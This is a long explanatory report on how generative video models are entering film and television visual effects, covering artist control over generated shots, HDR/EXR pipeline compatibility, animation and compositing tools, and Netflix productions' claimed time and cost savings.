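In the VFX Voice roundtable, Christopher Nichols, who directs special projects at the research lab of the rendering-software company Chaos, said that instead of ten films a year with 1,000 VFX artists on each, he expected "more like 1,000 films with 100 names per project". He expected independent filmmakers to make shots that only high-end vendors could once produce, and the vendors to move on to more ambitious work.

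Nichols's figures imply that the number of credits would rise from 10,000 to 100,000, although a credit can stand for a week's work or a year's. He gave no evidence that the number of films would rise a hundredfold, and seems to have meant the numbers as an illustration. He has worked at effects companies, according to his profile in *Industry roundtable James Cameron AI Sinners and indie films*, and his employer would gain if more people made computer graphics.

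There is some evidence that cheaper tools create projects. Small teams have used Flow Studio to revive scripts that they could not previously afford to produce, according to No Film School. Savings can also lead to more effects within an existing production, without necessarily eliminating jobs. On the series *Superman & Lois*, Olmos used an AI tool to relight footage, and the compositors added interactive lighting and other effects that would otherwise have taken too long or cost too much, he told Mazerolle.

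The film-maker Cary Woods makes a broader argument from history in *Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* (2026). Woods writes that sound, digital cameras and computer-generated imagery all changed cinema without ending the need for creative vision, and that AI could bring stories to the screen that would otherwise never be filmed. This is more reassuring for directors than for effects artists, because a film can keep its director's vision while employing far fewer people to carry it out.

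Vendors are less confident than Nichols that demand will make up the difference. Mathieu Raynault, whose effects company had 55 people, told VFX Voice in 2025 that more productive artists might mean fewer jobs than at the peak before the 2023 strikes. A year later, in *Entering 2026*, he warned that studio heads may tighten budgets because they expect AI to make effects cheaper. Vendors could then lose income before the software saves them money. Sébastien Moreau, head of Rodeo FX, also expected tighter budgets on many projects, although he saw no slowdown in demand for high-quality work.

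New films also need viewers, and No Film School notes that cheaper production does not solve the problems of marketing and distribution. New films may not employ professional effects artists either, a point Narayan and colleagues make by distinguishing access to tools from access to the labour market. A filmmaker who can now generate a spaceship may never hire anyone to build one. Nichols's total depends heavily on his assumption that each new film will still credit 100 artists. With effects teams of five, a size Flow Studio already serves, 1,000 films would produce 5,000 credits, half as many as the ten big films he started with.

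## How far artists can control a generated shot

Supervisors at large vendors say lack of control keeps generated footage out of expensive shots. A good test of control is a routine note from a director, such as "same shot, smoke thinner on the left".

In the traditional process, thinning the smoke on the left side of a shot is a small job. The smoke has its own layer, so the compositor can fade it there with a soft-edged mask without changing anything else in the shot.

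### What a written prompt leaves open

A prompt can describe a smoky street, but countless different clips would fit the description. If an artist then asks for the same shot with an object further left or the smoke thinner, the request doesn't give an exact position or amount. Keeping the shot the same is harder still, because it means preserving one particular arrangement of pixels, most of which the original prompt never specified.

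Jo, Sakashita and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people from online communities of AI filmmakers for *Map2Video*, first posted in December 2025. Half (17) had trouble keeping the look and layout of scenes consistent. Twelve said that models did not follow their prompts properly, 11 struggled to place characters, and nine had difficulty with composition and camera movement. The respondents had chosen to work with these tools, so their complaints probably don't come from hostility to AI.

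The researchers then watched five of the 34 make clips with Runway. Terms such as "screen left" and "foreground" gave varying results, and camera moves often defaulted to generic angles despite detailed prompts, so the filmmakers generated many takes and kept the usable ones. That can work for a personal short film, but a vendor asked to change the smoke in a shot can't send the director new takes in which the street has changed too.

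### Getting a clip back and changing part of it

A video generator starts from noise, which the computer produces from a number called the seed. The same seed, prompt, settings, model and software can therefore return the same clip, though some hardware introduces tiny differences. An artist who runs a downloaded model can keep all five fixed. An online service may update its model or not let users set the seed, and then nobody can regenerate the clip. A higher resolution needs a larger block of noise, so it usually gives a different clip even if the seed and everything else stay the same.

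Repeatability only gives the director the same shot again. A director who wants a clip that differs in one place needs local editing. Suppose the artist keeps the seed and changes "thick smoke" to "thin smoke". Both versions start from identical noise, but the prompt guides every step, so the new wording changes the first prediction, possibly anywhere in the frame, and the differences can grow with each later step. Because the early steps settle most of the layout, one changed word may move a window or alter the actor's stride as well as thin the smoke. Sometimes the change stays local, but the artist can't rely on it. When Jo and colleagues tested a prompt-based tool, it often regenerated the entire background after a user described a camera move or mentioned a bus stop or a tree.

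### Depth maps, poses and rough 3D scenes

Conditioning a model on an extra input, such as a depth map, lets artists specify some of what a text prompt leaves open. In one common design, a second network processes this input and adds its results to the main network's calculations at each step. A strength setting determines how closely the shot follows the input.

| Input | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
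|---|---|---|
| Depth map for every frame | The distance and rough shape of what is in view | Colours, materials and light |
| Pose (a moving stick figure) | Body position and gestures | Clothes and surroundings |
| First and last frames | The picture at each end of the clip | Movement and timing in between |
| Reference image | The look of a character, object or style | Where it is and what it does |
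| Rough 3D scene | Layout, camera path and the actors' positions | Surface detail and fine movement |

*PrevizWhiz* (Hu, Brudy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental previs tool that combines several of these inputs. The user arranges simple furniture and figures in a 3D scene and records a camera path. The user can also add a reference video for gestures and expressions, from which the software extracts moving skeletons. An image model then restyles a frame of the rough scene, and a video model generates the clip from that frame and the recorded movement.

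The tool has four settings for how closely the restyled frame follows the 3D scene. The image model normally works in 20 steps. "Strict" skips five of them, which preserves more of the original colour and layout, and sets the depth control's strength to 0.7. "Faithful" skips one step and "Flexible" skips none, and both keep the strength at 0.7. "Loose" also skips none but lowers the strength to 0.3, which lets the layout change too.

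Ten people tried the tool on a bedroom scene and a street scene, in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes. Eight were filmmakers or other creative professionals, and two were 3D or animation specialists. Seven of the ten preferred "Faithful". The median rating was 4 for creative control but only 3 for whether the result matched what participants had imagined, which the researchers describe as mixed agreement. One participant said of such tools, "We don't dare promise clients", because the results were hard to control and took time to refine. The study came from the research arm of Autodesk, which sells 3D software, and did not compare the tool with another. The team also used a small video model to save time, so the faults in its pictures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

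The experiment by Jo and colleagues is better evidence about control because the two tools it compared ran the same models. Twelve filmmakers, five of them students, tried to copy three street shots that the researchers had filmed. With one tool, they made a reference picture and wrote prompts. With the other, they drew the subject's path on a map, set the camera's pan, tilt and zoom on a street-view panorama, and had the model generate only the area inside a moving mask. The median error in the camera's rotation was 15.6 degrees with prompts and 4.0 degrees with the map tool. On a shot with a sideways pan, it was 30.7 degrees with prompts and 6.4 degrees with the map tool. Participants rated their creative control at 2.5 out of 7 with prompts and 5.9 with the map tool.

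The map tool did better because it left less for the model to generate. The camera move and background both came from the panorama, and all twelve participants gave the tool full marks for keeping the location consistent. Inside the mask, where the model still generated the content, jumps, somersaults and combined actions often failed. When participants could make whatever they liked, they needed more video attempts with the map (5.75 on average, against 3.68) and saved no time. In the copying task, they finished in about 20 minutes with the map instead of 25.

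Artists gain much of their control by making decisions outside the model and feeding it the results. Preparing these inputs resembles the layout, camera work and rough animation that vendors already do, but requires far less detail. Eyeline worked this way in 2025. Kevin Baillie said in TheWrap's *Inside Netflix’s Bid to Supercharge Faster, More Efficient VFX* that the company used commercially available video models, and that its "special sauce" was in how it prepared the ingredients. Eyeline's researchers had also built FlashDepth, a tool that estimates depth maps from video.

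### Editing existing footage

A depth map is little help with smoke, which has no solid surface to measure, so the artist needs a tool that starts from the existing clip. In July 2025, Runway released Aleph, a model that changes footage according to a written prompt. PetaPixel's *Runway’s New Model Can Transform Existing Video Footage Using Just a Prompt* (2025) showed a demonstration in which Aleph added a crowd behind an American football player. Aleph kept the filmed player, but the artist still had to describe the change in words.

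Newer tools let artists show the change they want by editing a single frame. With Runway's Aleph 2.0, released in May 2026, the user edits one frame as a still picture, and the model applies the edit to up to 30 seconds of 1080p video, including across cuts (Runway's *Introducing Aleph 2.0 and Edit Studio* (2026)). Adobe's *Modify videos by editing frames* explains how to do the same in Firefly, using either Aleph 2 or one of two versions of a rival model, Ray3. Seedance 2.0 can also change specified regions, characters or actions in an existing video, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

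For the smoke note, an artist could export a frame, thin the smoke on the left in an image editor and show the still to the director before generating anything. This improves on prompting, but smoke changes shape constantly and the edited frame shows only one moment. The model still has to generate the thinner smoke drifting through more than a hundred other frames, along with the parts of the wall that the thick smoke hid.

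An edit also has to leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Runway says that most AI video editors change more than the user asked for, adding cuts or altering objects, and that Aleph 2.0 does not. Runway has a commercial interest in that comparison, and its announcement includes no measurement of how much changes outside the edited area. This would be easy to test by comparing that part of a clip before and after an edit. The test would need to cover several rounds of edits, since small errors could accumulate when each edit starts from the last result.

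A mask gives the artist firmer control over what changes. The artist marks an area, the model generates new material inside it, and the compositor lays only that area over the original clip, so everything outside stays exactly the same. This can be a drawback with smoke, because thinner smoke would let more daylight reach the pavement, but any pavement outside the mask will stay dark. The artist must then brighten it by hand, or enlarge the mask and risk more unwanted changes.

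### Training on a production's own material

A reference image gives a model one view of a character, while fine-tuning can train it on many views by adjusting some of the numbers inside the model. The usual way to do this with less computation is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

Much of a network consists of matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the signals passing through. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million values, and full fine-tuning would adjust all of them. LoRA leaves this original matrix, *W*, unchanged and adds a correction made from two much thinner ones:

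*W′ = W + BA*

At a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, while *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Training therefore adjusts 131,072 values in total, less than 1% of the original number. *A* reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16, and *B* expands those back to 4,096, so the correction can alter the layer's output in only 16 independent directions. That can be enough to teach a particular face, costume or drawing style to a model that already generates people and clothes well. The files are small, so a production can keep one for each character and load it when needed.

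Hu and colleagues used LoRAs for both characters and styles. To put several characters in one picture, their software drew a mask around each one, widened it by 12 to 18 pixels to avoid visible seams, and applied that character's LoRA inside it. It used a separate prompt for the background.

The training pictures need careful selection and captioning, and the researchers warn that the available material is uneven across styles and demographic groups. A film production has the advantage of plenty of footage and costume photographs of its cast, if they consent to this use. In the PrevizWhiz tests, character LoRAs made close-ups more faithful but often did worse in wide shots or when something partly hid the character. Adding characters slowed generation considerably. An important prop might need its own LoRA.

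LoRA also doesn't help artists direct a scene. A costume LoRA can put the right coat on an actor, but it doesn't determine where the actor stands or when he turns round. A LoRA trained on a film's smoke wouldn't let an artist thin the smoke on the left side of the frame.

InterPositive, a company Netflix bought from Ben Affleck, is a commercial attempt to fit a model to one production. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* reported that its model trains solely on a production's dailies, the raw footage from each day's filming. In a statement published by Netflix, Affleck said his team had earlier filmed material on a soundstage to train a first model. The resulting tool's uses with dailies include relighting a scene, replacing a background and removing stunt rigging (The Next Web, 2026). Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, said that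 tailoring the model to each production gives it control and consistency that are hard to get elsewhere, but that the model was not yet ready for every production.

### Matching one shot to the next

A film may return to the same street for dozens of shots. In the traditional process, those shots all use the same 3D model, so a doorway stays in place unless somebody moves it. Generated clips come from separate runs that share only the inputs an artist gives them, so the doorway may shift between clips. Models that generate several shots in one run can match those shots better, but only up to the length of one clip.

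Hu and colleagues found that props, lighting and costumes often changed between clips, even on their tool's stricter settings. Jo and colleagues observed one filmmaker who worked around this problem by matching the last frame of each clip to the first frame of the next. Others chose plain backgrounds, kept the background out of focus or cut to close-ups to make changes harder to see. These tricks work, but directors who depend on them have to plan shots around the software's limits.

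Both studies used versions of Wan 2.1, an open model older than the current leading systems. The mismatches are probably smaller with Seedance 2.5, which accepts many reference images, and Aleph 2.0, which can edit across several shots, but neither study measured how much smaller. Reference images also don't fully determine the layout of a street, because the model still has to fill in any angle they don't show. A rough 3D scene keeps the layout fixed from every angle, so artists will probably keep building such scenes even if a model supplies all the surface detail.

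### Details that no camera recorded

Some newer models can "reshoot" a scene after filming by showing a recorded performance from a different camera path. The new path may bring into view things that the original camera didn't record. *Hybrid Cinematography* (Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), an October study from Cornell University and Google, calls this the risk of hallucination, the usual term for content that a model makes up.

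The researchers distinguish three kinds of missing information. The camera may never have recorded a surface from the required side, may have recorded it in too little detail for a close-up, or may have missed an actor's face at a particular moment. The crew can film more of a wall later, but they can't recover the actor's expression from that take.

One mobile app helps filmmakers plan shots whose camera move will be changed later by a generative model. It builds a rough 3D copy of the recorded scene and highlights the parts the model would have to generate because the camera didn't capture them. A slider runs from 0, the original camera move, to 1, the move the crew now wants. As the filmmaker drags it toward 1, the gaps grow. The filmmaker can then shorten the move, film extra material while the set is still standing, or let the model fill the gaps. The app does not predict how convincing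 the generated parts will look.

Seven filmmakers with four to 15 years' experience tested an AI reshoot tool. None of them would let a model generate the performer, and one cinematographer said there should be "nothing to be hallucinated on the face". Most accepted generated background walls but wanted to protect important props, dressed sets and on-screen text. Their median comfort with AI reshoots rose from 4 to 6 out of 7 during the study, but the researchers measured this just after demonstrating their own tool, so it is weak evidence of what the filmmakers would do on a paid job. One participant also saw a practical problem with the method, because if he had known which camera moves he would want later, he would have filmed them in the first place.

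Better models will make a generated expression more convincing, but it still won't be the one the actor gave. This matters less for much visual-effects work, because artists have always invented buildings and landscapes. They reuse the approved design in the next shot, whereas a model may generate a different building each time unless someone saves the first one and supplies it as a reference.

### Mousavi's 60–70%

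Mohsen Mousavi, Eyeline's vice president for virtual pioneering, spoke about the company's use of generative AI at an October 2026 conference in Turin (VIEW Conference's *Mohsen Mousavi*). According to *«Не просто жмём кнопки»* ("We don't just press buttons"), a report on the Russian film site Фильм Про, he said generative models can do 60–70% of the work. The report says the last 30% is what matters in film, and that it consists of keeping frames stable so that faces do not drift, reaching the required resolution, and giving artists full creative control.

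Eyeline delivers finished shots, so Mousavi has seen where the tools fail after the planning stage. He also spoke after Aleph 2.0 and Seedance 2.5 had come out, so his view is less likely to be outdated than the complaints artists made in early 2025. But he may not have had those products in mind, because Фильм Про reports that Eyeline now relies on its own models and research and avoids ready-made generators, a change from the commercial models Baillie described in 2025. Eyeline also benefits if film companies believe they need both AI and skilled artists.

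Mousavi put creative control, resolution and stability in the last 30%. The newest editing models have probably improved most on creative control, since an artist can now supply an edited frame or mark a region. Resolution still varies. Aleph 2.0 edits at 1080p, which has a quarter as many pixels as Kling's 4K. Stability is hard to judge from the makers' descriptions, because a face that drifts slightly may look fine in a short demonstration but wrong next to the other shots in a scene.

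The figure is a rule of thumb. The hours saved depend on how long artists take to finish the work, as with the freelancer Isabelle's estimate that AI gets a roto artist 75% of the way. Suppose a shot used to need 100 hours. If a model does 65 hours of that work and artists do the rest at their usual pace, the shot now needs 35. If the artists instead spend 80 hours correcting the model's output, the saving is only 20 hours.

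Фильм Про reports Mousavi as saying that generated water is still unpredictable and that effects artists often have to break the physics of a liquid to get the look a director wants. In late 2026 Eyeline, a well-funded effects company, was still trying to build generated fluids whose thickness, speed and foam an artist can set with keyframes. Smoke behaves as a fluid too, so following the note "smoke thinner on the left" requires similar control. For now, the safest approach may be to generate the street without smoke and add the smoke as a separate simulated or filmed layer, which a compositor can fade on the left in a few minutes.

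## Whether generated footage fits compositing and animation software

Before a compositor can add smoke to generated footage of a street, the footage has to open in Nuke, the compositing program most large vendors use, and work alongside filmed and rendered material. Early video models produced the kind of file people watch on a phone. Film pipelines need files that hold much more image data than the eye can see, because artists will keep changing the picture.

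### What a film pipeline expects from an image

Film and effects software mostly works with scene-linear images, in which each number is proportional to the light in the scene. *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* (Korem, Oumoumad and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual scale, on which a white sheet of paper is 1.0 and a headlight or the sun can reach 10, 100 or thousands. Ordinary video records how bright the screen should be, on a scale from 0 to 255, so the paper and the sun may both be recorded as 255.

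The effects company Industrial Light & Magic released the OpenEXR image format in 2003 to store a larger range of brightness. OpenEXR's technical introduction lists 30 stops, or doublings of light, for the 16-bit version, with 1,024 steps in each, compared with seven to ten stops and roughly 20 to 70 steps per stop in most 8-bit formats.

Suppose a doorway in the street is between 1/32 and 1/16 as bright as white paper, and the colourist wants it two stops brighter, which means multiplying the light by four. An 8-bit file typically stores light on a curve close to this one:

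*level = 255 × light^(1/2.2)*

The doorway therefore occupies 20 levels, from 53 to 72. Brightening spreads those 20 tones over 36 levels, from 100 to 135. Levels 53, 54, 55 and 56 become 100, 101, 103 and 105, skipping 102 and 104. Nobody may notice on a rough wooden door, but on a smooth wall or in smoke the missing tones can show up as bands. In the OpenEXR file, the doorway has 1,024 steps both before and after the change, because the format stores the power of two separately from the finer steps, and multiplying by four changes only the power.

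Bright areas lose more detail. If the sky is four times as bright as paper and a cloud eight times, an 8-bit file may store both as 255. Darkening them by three stops then produces a flat grey patch, whereas in OpenEXR it gives 0.5 for the sky and 1.0 for the cloud, so the cloud is visible again.

Saving an 8-bit clip as an EXR file doesn't restore the lost tones, so the doorway still has only 20. Ten-bit video such as Kling 4.0's helps because it has more levels, but they still have to cover the whole range from black to white.

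Files in a pipeline must also specify which red, green and blue their pixel values refer to. The Academy Color Encoding System (ACES) defines several colour spaces, with fixed conversions between them, so that two vendors can work on the same sequence and keep its colour consistent.

An EXR file can also carry layers alongside the picture, such as the distance to each point (depth), the direction each surface faces (its normal) and mattes for separate objects. With a depth layer, a compositor can add fog that thickens with distance. Narayan and colleagues add that vendors expect a process to give the same result every time, and that tools that reduce an image to 8 bits struggle to get past the exploratory stage.

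### From 8-bit video to EXR

Video models lacked dynamic range mainly because developers trained them on web video, nearly all of it 8-bit. Scene-linear footage is scarce, and a standard model handles it badly. Korem and colleagues passed scene-linear footage through the encoder and decoder of Lightricks' video model LTX-2.5, and the result scored about 14 decibels on a measure of accuracy where higher is better.

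Their remedy was to change the numbers before the model received them. They used a standard ACES curve that gives each stop an equal share of a scale from 0 to 1. Except in very deep shadows, it is:

*stored value = (log₂(light) + 9.72) / 17.52*

A sheet of white paper has a value of about 0.55, and the top of the scale represents light 223 times as bright. The same encoder and decoder then scored about 30 decibels. Training a small add-on (a LoRA) to convert ordinary video into this form took about 300 synthetic clips and eight hours on one graphics processor.

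On 50 clips from professional ARRI cameras, their method scored 29.8 decibels, compared with 24.3 for the next best method, from *DiffHDR* (2026). Most of the researchers work for Lightricks, which sells this conversion, and the clips were only 49 frames long at 720p. The score is also a poor guide to highlight quality, since a simpler version that retrained only the decoder reached 29.4 decibels but flickered more and left bright windows blank. Still, 300 clips and a day's computing were enough to add this much range, which suggests that the 8-bit limit is not fundamental.

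The added range is invented, though. Beier's *Beeble SwitchHDR 2.0* (2026), a report on a competing converter, describes this as "reconstruction, not retrieval". In a filmed plate, it can put a cloud where the real sky had none. A generated street never had a real sky, so a plausible cloud is good enough as long as it matches the next shot.

Luma AI's Ray3 offered 16-bit EXR export in September 2025, which fxguide's *Ray3 brings 16-bit HDR generative video* contrasted with the 8-bit output of earlier models. Its successor, Ray3.2, came out in June 2026, and Luma AI's *Luma Introduces Ray3.2 Model & API* (2026) gives its limits as 1080p and 20 seconds. Replicate, a service that hosts the model, allows high dynamic range (HDR) only on five-second clips, according to its page *Luma Ray 3.2*. Clips can also be converted after they are generated. LTX's *HDR Video Workflows* says its converter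 accepts generated clips as well as filmed ones, so a model without EXR export can still supply a film pipeline.

| Tool in late 2026 | Starts from | Largest EXR picture | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luma's Ray3.2 | Text, images or video | 1080p | Up to 20 seconds when editing video; 5 seconds for HDR on Replicate |
| LTX-2.5, native HDR | An EXR still or sequence | 8K | Set by the user or the source |
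| LTX's converter | 8-bit video | 8K | Follows the source |
| Beeble's SwitchHDR 2.0 | 8-bit video | 4K | 480 frames, or 20 seconds at 24 frames a second |

According to Luma AI's *Build with Luma APIs*, Luma charges three times its standard price for EXR output, and its tools for extending clips or changing their aspect ratio don't support HDR.

LTX-2.5 comes closest to fitting compositing software, because it accepts and returns a production's EXR files. But the version for ComfyUI, a popular program for running models, keeps only three channels, as LTX's *Working with EXR & HDR* explains. It discards any transparency, depth layers, mattes and camera information in the original file. A compositor can copy these back from the original, but the old depth layer won't match if the model has moved something. The software can also trim a sequence to a length it accepts, so a 120-frame shot may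 come back with 113 frames.

According to LTX, the model preserves about 99% of the range, but range is only one part of accuracy. The 30 decibels that Korem and colleagues measured correspond to a typical error of roughly 3% of the scale's peak. Nearly all of that error came from the encoder and decoder, since the conversion curve alone was almost lossless. Even parts of a plate that nobody asked to change will come back slightly different, so compositors have good reason to keep the original pixels wherever they can.

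### Moving one hand

A better image file does little for an animator, who works with animation curves. In Maya, a standard animation program, these curves record how each control on a character's rig changes over time. If the director wants the left hand higher at frame 60, the animator selects the wrist or elbow control and moves a few points on its curves. The face, legs and other hand have their own curves, so they don't change.

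A generated clip of a character has no rig, so an animator can't select the wrist and adjust it. An editing model can repaint the hand, but each further correction means repainting it again. The clip also doesn't give the studio a character it can use in another shot, whereas a rig built once can be used for a whole series.

Motion capture from video can partly convert generated footage into editable animation. The software estimates where a person's joints are in every frame and converts those positions into rotations for a rig. Autodesk's Flow Studio does this with footage of actors. An artist can open the result in Maya or Blender, fix feet that slide along the floor, and then change the pose, for example by raising a hand. A single camera shows depth poorly, so an arm pointing at the lens often needs correcting.

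An animator could in principle do the same with a generated clip, using it as a reference performance. But the studio would then need a modelled, textured and rigged character to apply the motion to, and someone would have to light and render it. The studio would still have to do most of the steps that generation was supposed to skip. Julian, the studio owner whose artists had to rebuild AI-generated designs in 3D, had the same problem with still images.

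Some video models track a performance to generate a new clip. Ray3.2, for example, tracks an actor's posture and up to eight faces, but the user receives only the new video. It would be much more useful to animators if it also exported the skeleton.

### Mattes, cameras and light as separate parts

Generative models have been more useful to compositors than to animators, because many of the layers compositors need are images. In November 2026, LTX added a service that takes a video and returns a matte separating the foreground from the background (LTX's *API Changelog*). This replaces some rotoscoping, but the service returns one matte for the whole foreground, so a compositor may still have to trace an actor standing in front of a car.

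Relighting needs more information, namely which way each point on a surface faces and what colour it would be in neutral light. The angle matters because brightness follows its cosine, so a matte surface turned 60 degrees away from a lamp receives half as much light as one facing it. With this information about an actor's face, Nuke can calculate how the face would look with the lamp somewhere else. SwitchLight, the tool Freddy Chavez Olmos used on *Superman & Lois*, estimates these layers from ordinary video, Mazerolle writes. Ben Abergel's team at the University of Southern California also uses AI to extract its effects layers. A renderer calculates such layers from the mesh, but a model estimates them from the picture, and the new light will flicker if the estimates change from frame to frame.

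Tracking software can recover a virtual camera from a generated clip of a street. An effects artist can load that camera into Houdini, a program for simulations, and make smoke that appears to hang in the street. The method relies on solid objects staying in place. If a window in the clip drifts by a few pixels, the error will carry into the camera path and the smoke may slide.

Lighting artists can also use generated images as light sources. LTX describes how to turn a still into a panoramic HDR light map for Blender, so that the colours of a generated street fall on a 3D car parked in it. The company says the result doesn't fully match a captured map but is a usable starting point.

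Nuke is changing to accept 3D scenes that lack a clean mesh, such as Gaussian splats. A Gaussian splat represents a scene as a very large number of soft coloured blobs, which software can usually build from photographs. Thacker (2026) reports in *Foundry releases Nuke 17.1* that this version added moving splats and a way to relight them. A compositor can then treat a captured place as a 3D object.

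Better compatibility can also reduce the work left for artists. On 2 December 2026, LTX released a service that takes a rough composite and matches the added element to the scene's light, shadows and reflections. This matching is a large part of what a compositor does by hand.

### ComfyUI, Griptape and Nuke

Nuke shows a shot as a diagram of boxes, or nodes, each of which does one operation and passes the picture to the next. ComfyUI uses the same kind of diagram for generative models. One node loads an EXR sequence, another adds a mask, others run the model, and the last writes new EXR files for Nuke. Artists can save the diagram and run it on the next shot with the same settings.

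Griptape connects different models and automated agents to a studio's other software. Foundry bought it in February 2026, saying it aimed to bring many models into secure professional workflows (Foundry, 2026). *Foundry Buys Griptape to Orchestrate AI* (Digital Production, 2026) explained that this differs from adding a chatbot because studios need repeatable steps, logs of what was done and links to the databases that track their files. By late October, a test version of Nuke 18 could connect to Griptape workflows (Beier, *Nuke 18 Beta*, 2026). According to Foundry's *News and awards*, Griptape supported LTX-2.5's effects tools from the day they launched in November.

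Artists are learning ComfyUI and Griptape in courses taught by the supervisor Eran Dinur (Failes (2026), in *VFX supervisor Eran Dinur discusses the big AI and ML changes*). The courses suggest demand for the skill, but they don't show how many vendors use these programs on paid shots.

These connections still fail, sometimes without warning. According to Luma's troubleshooting notes, a link to a source clip expires after about an hour, and the service then silently ignores the clip and generates from the prompt alone. LTX's *HDR Video (IC-LoRA) Beta* warns that an earlier test release silently failed to write EXR files unless the user had changed a setting. Online services can also change while a film is still in production. LTX announced in early September 2026 that it would retire the first version of its video-generation interface, and shut it down seven weeks later, though studios can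 still run a downloaded copy of its model.

### Which incompatibilities will last

The incompatibility of image files was a temporary engineering problem that is now mostly solved. Artists complained in early 2025 about compressed 8-bit output, which was a real obstacle, but a vendor can now get around it with a converter. Lost channels and trimmed frames are ordinary software faults that a developer could fix in weeks.

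Estimated layers will probably remain less reliable than rendered ones for some time, but they are useful as long as repairing them takes less time than making layers from scratch. Animation is harder because a finished clip contains no record of which controls an animator would want, so a model has to infer them or generate the rig and its motion from the start. That looks possible, but it is a different product from a video generator, and improving image quality does not help build it.

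If a model delivered a finished shot that the director approved as it was, much of this, such as mattes and rigs, would be unnecessary. But the colourist would still have to match the shot to the ones around it and prepare versions for cinemas and different television screens, so it would need enough dynamic range and managed colour even if no artist opened it in Nuke. Shots that combine generated material with a filmed actor need more, because the actor's footage arrives in the production's format and both have to be brought into a common one.

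Luma describes the EXR output of its Ray3.14 model as a source asset with room for adjustment. Barona tells customers in *HDR, EXR & Color Spaces* that they are "not getting final pixels." How many people a vendor needs to make those adjustments depends on how often clients ask for changes and whether an editing model can make them without altering the rest of the shot. If it can, vendors no longer need separate layers to address a director's notes, and they lose one of their best technical reasons for building shots the traditional way.

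## What film and television productions have done with generative models

Several released series and films contain generated footage, and some of the people who made them have said how much time or money it saved. These figures are the most direct evidence on whether a generated shot costs less than a conventional one. But they come from executives, directors and software companies that want the technology to look good, and each figure depends on what the speaker chose to compare it with.

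| Production | Generated material on screen | Time or cost given | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Eternaut* (Netflix, 2025) | One building collapse | Ten times faster, at about a tenth of the cost | Netflix's estimate for traditional effects |
| *The American Experiment* (Netflix, 2026) | 17 minutes | Twice as fast, at half the cost | Other available methods |
| *Brasil 70* (Netflix, 2026) | Stadium crowds | None | Cutting the shots |
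| *House of David*, season 1 (Amazon, 2025) | About 73 of 850 effects shots | A couple of weeks for one scene | Four to five months by traditional methods |
| *House of David*, season 2 (Amazon, 2025) | 350 to 400 shots | Under $5 million an episode | Studio estimates of $12–15 million |

### Ten days to finish *The Eternaut*

The Argentine science-fiction series *The Eternaut* needed a shot of an apartment block collapsing in Buenos Aires, but the production had already committed its whole budget and had ten days left, according to TheWrap. Netflix gave the job to two companies it owned, Eyeline Studios and the effects vendor Scanline. Their artists used commercially available video models, guided by a rough digital version of the building. Kevin Baillie of Eyeline said traditional effects would have cost about ten times as much.

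The Netflix series *The Eternaut* used generative AI to show a building falling. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told analysts that the team finished ten times faster than it could have with traditional tools, and that the traditional cost "just wouldn't have been feasible for a show in that budget". Broadcast reported his remarks under the headline *The Eternaut series used generative AI instead of VFX for falling building*, which is misleading because visual-effects artists did the work.

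Both comparisons are with a version of the scene that nobody made. "Ten times faster" could also refer to either calendar days or hours of work. Suppose five artists finished the collapse in ten days, using 50 days of work. If a vendor would have needed the same five people for 100 days, the models saved 450 days of work. If the vendor would have needed only two people over those 100 days, because much of the time is spent waiting for renders and approvals, the models saved 150 days of work.

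The tenfold difference in cost is better evidence that the scene took less labour, because labour is a vendor's main expense. But Baillie also said Eyeline had spent a couple of years developing its way of preparing material for the models, and the comparison probably leaves out that time.

According to Netflix, no vendor lost this job, because the production could not afford to hire one. But a vendor may lose work on the next series with a collapsing building. A producer who has seen this done in ten days can set a small effects budget from the start, and it will then look as if the production could never have afforded a vendor.

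### Netflix as both client and vendor

Netflix bought the visual-effects vendor Scanline in 2021. In 2025 it merged Scanline with Eyeline Studios, its virtual production and research unit, and called the combined company Eyeline. One division makes visual effects, a second applies newer methods such as generative AI to productions, and a third does research. Eyeline also works for other studios, on productions including *Daredevil: Born Again* and the next *Godzilla x Kong* film.

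Most of Eyeline's reputation comes from conventional effects. Netflix's *Bringing the Best in VFX and Virtual Production Together as Eyeline* lists an Emmy for the second season of *Andor* and a technical Academy Award for Flowline, Scanline's fluid-simulation software. TheWrap reported that, at the time of the merger, Eyeline mostly improved or replaced individual tools in the existing pipeline and helped productions develop characters and visual styles before filming.

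Eyeline, which had generated the collapse in *The Eternaut*, was also still recruiting artists in 2025. Its chief executive, Jeff Shapiro, said it was hiring and growing in Korea and India, and it had opened a production hub in Hyderabad that March. But vendors were moving work to India long before generative video, and growth there could accompany cuts elsewhere.

Because Eyeline belongs to Netflix, outsiders can't easily check its savings. A production can compare an independent vendor's bid and invoice with a rival's, but when one part of Netflix works for another, the price depends partly on internal accounting.

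### What counts as one of 300 titles

Netflix's *Q3 25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) gives two more examples of productions using generative AI. The makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* combined it with volumetric capture, which records a performance in three dimensions, to make characters look younger in the opening flashback. The producers of the Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* used generative tools before filming to explore costumes and set designs. Only the *Happy Gilmore 2* work produced final pixels, meaning images that appear in the released film. The film had 126 million views by mid-October 2025, which suggests that one altered scene did not put audiences off.

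According to Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), by July 2026 productions had used generative workflows in roughly 300 of its titles that year, with the largest share of the work in post-production. Netflix said the tools increasingly gave better results than traditional methods, sooner and at a lower cost, and that some productions would have left out important shots without them.

The count treats a title that used a model for a costume sketch the same as one that used it for a battle scene. The total would be 300 generated shots if each title contained one, and more than 100,000 if each contained as many as the second season of *House of David*. Work described as "post-production" also may not appear in the finished film, because editors often use temporary effects while they cut and replace them later. The number is good evidence that people across Netflix's productions now try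 these tools, but it doesn't measure how many shots or jobs the tools affected.

Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, calls the figure of around 300 titles a significant jump from the handful of examples Netflix had discussed before. The increase probably reflects rapid growth, since Netflix also said that use was "scaling quickly". But the rate of growth can't be calculated from the earlier examples, because they were never a full count of the titles that used generative AI.

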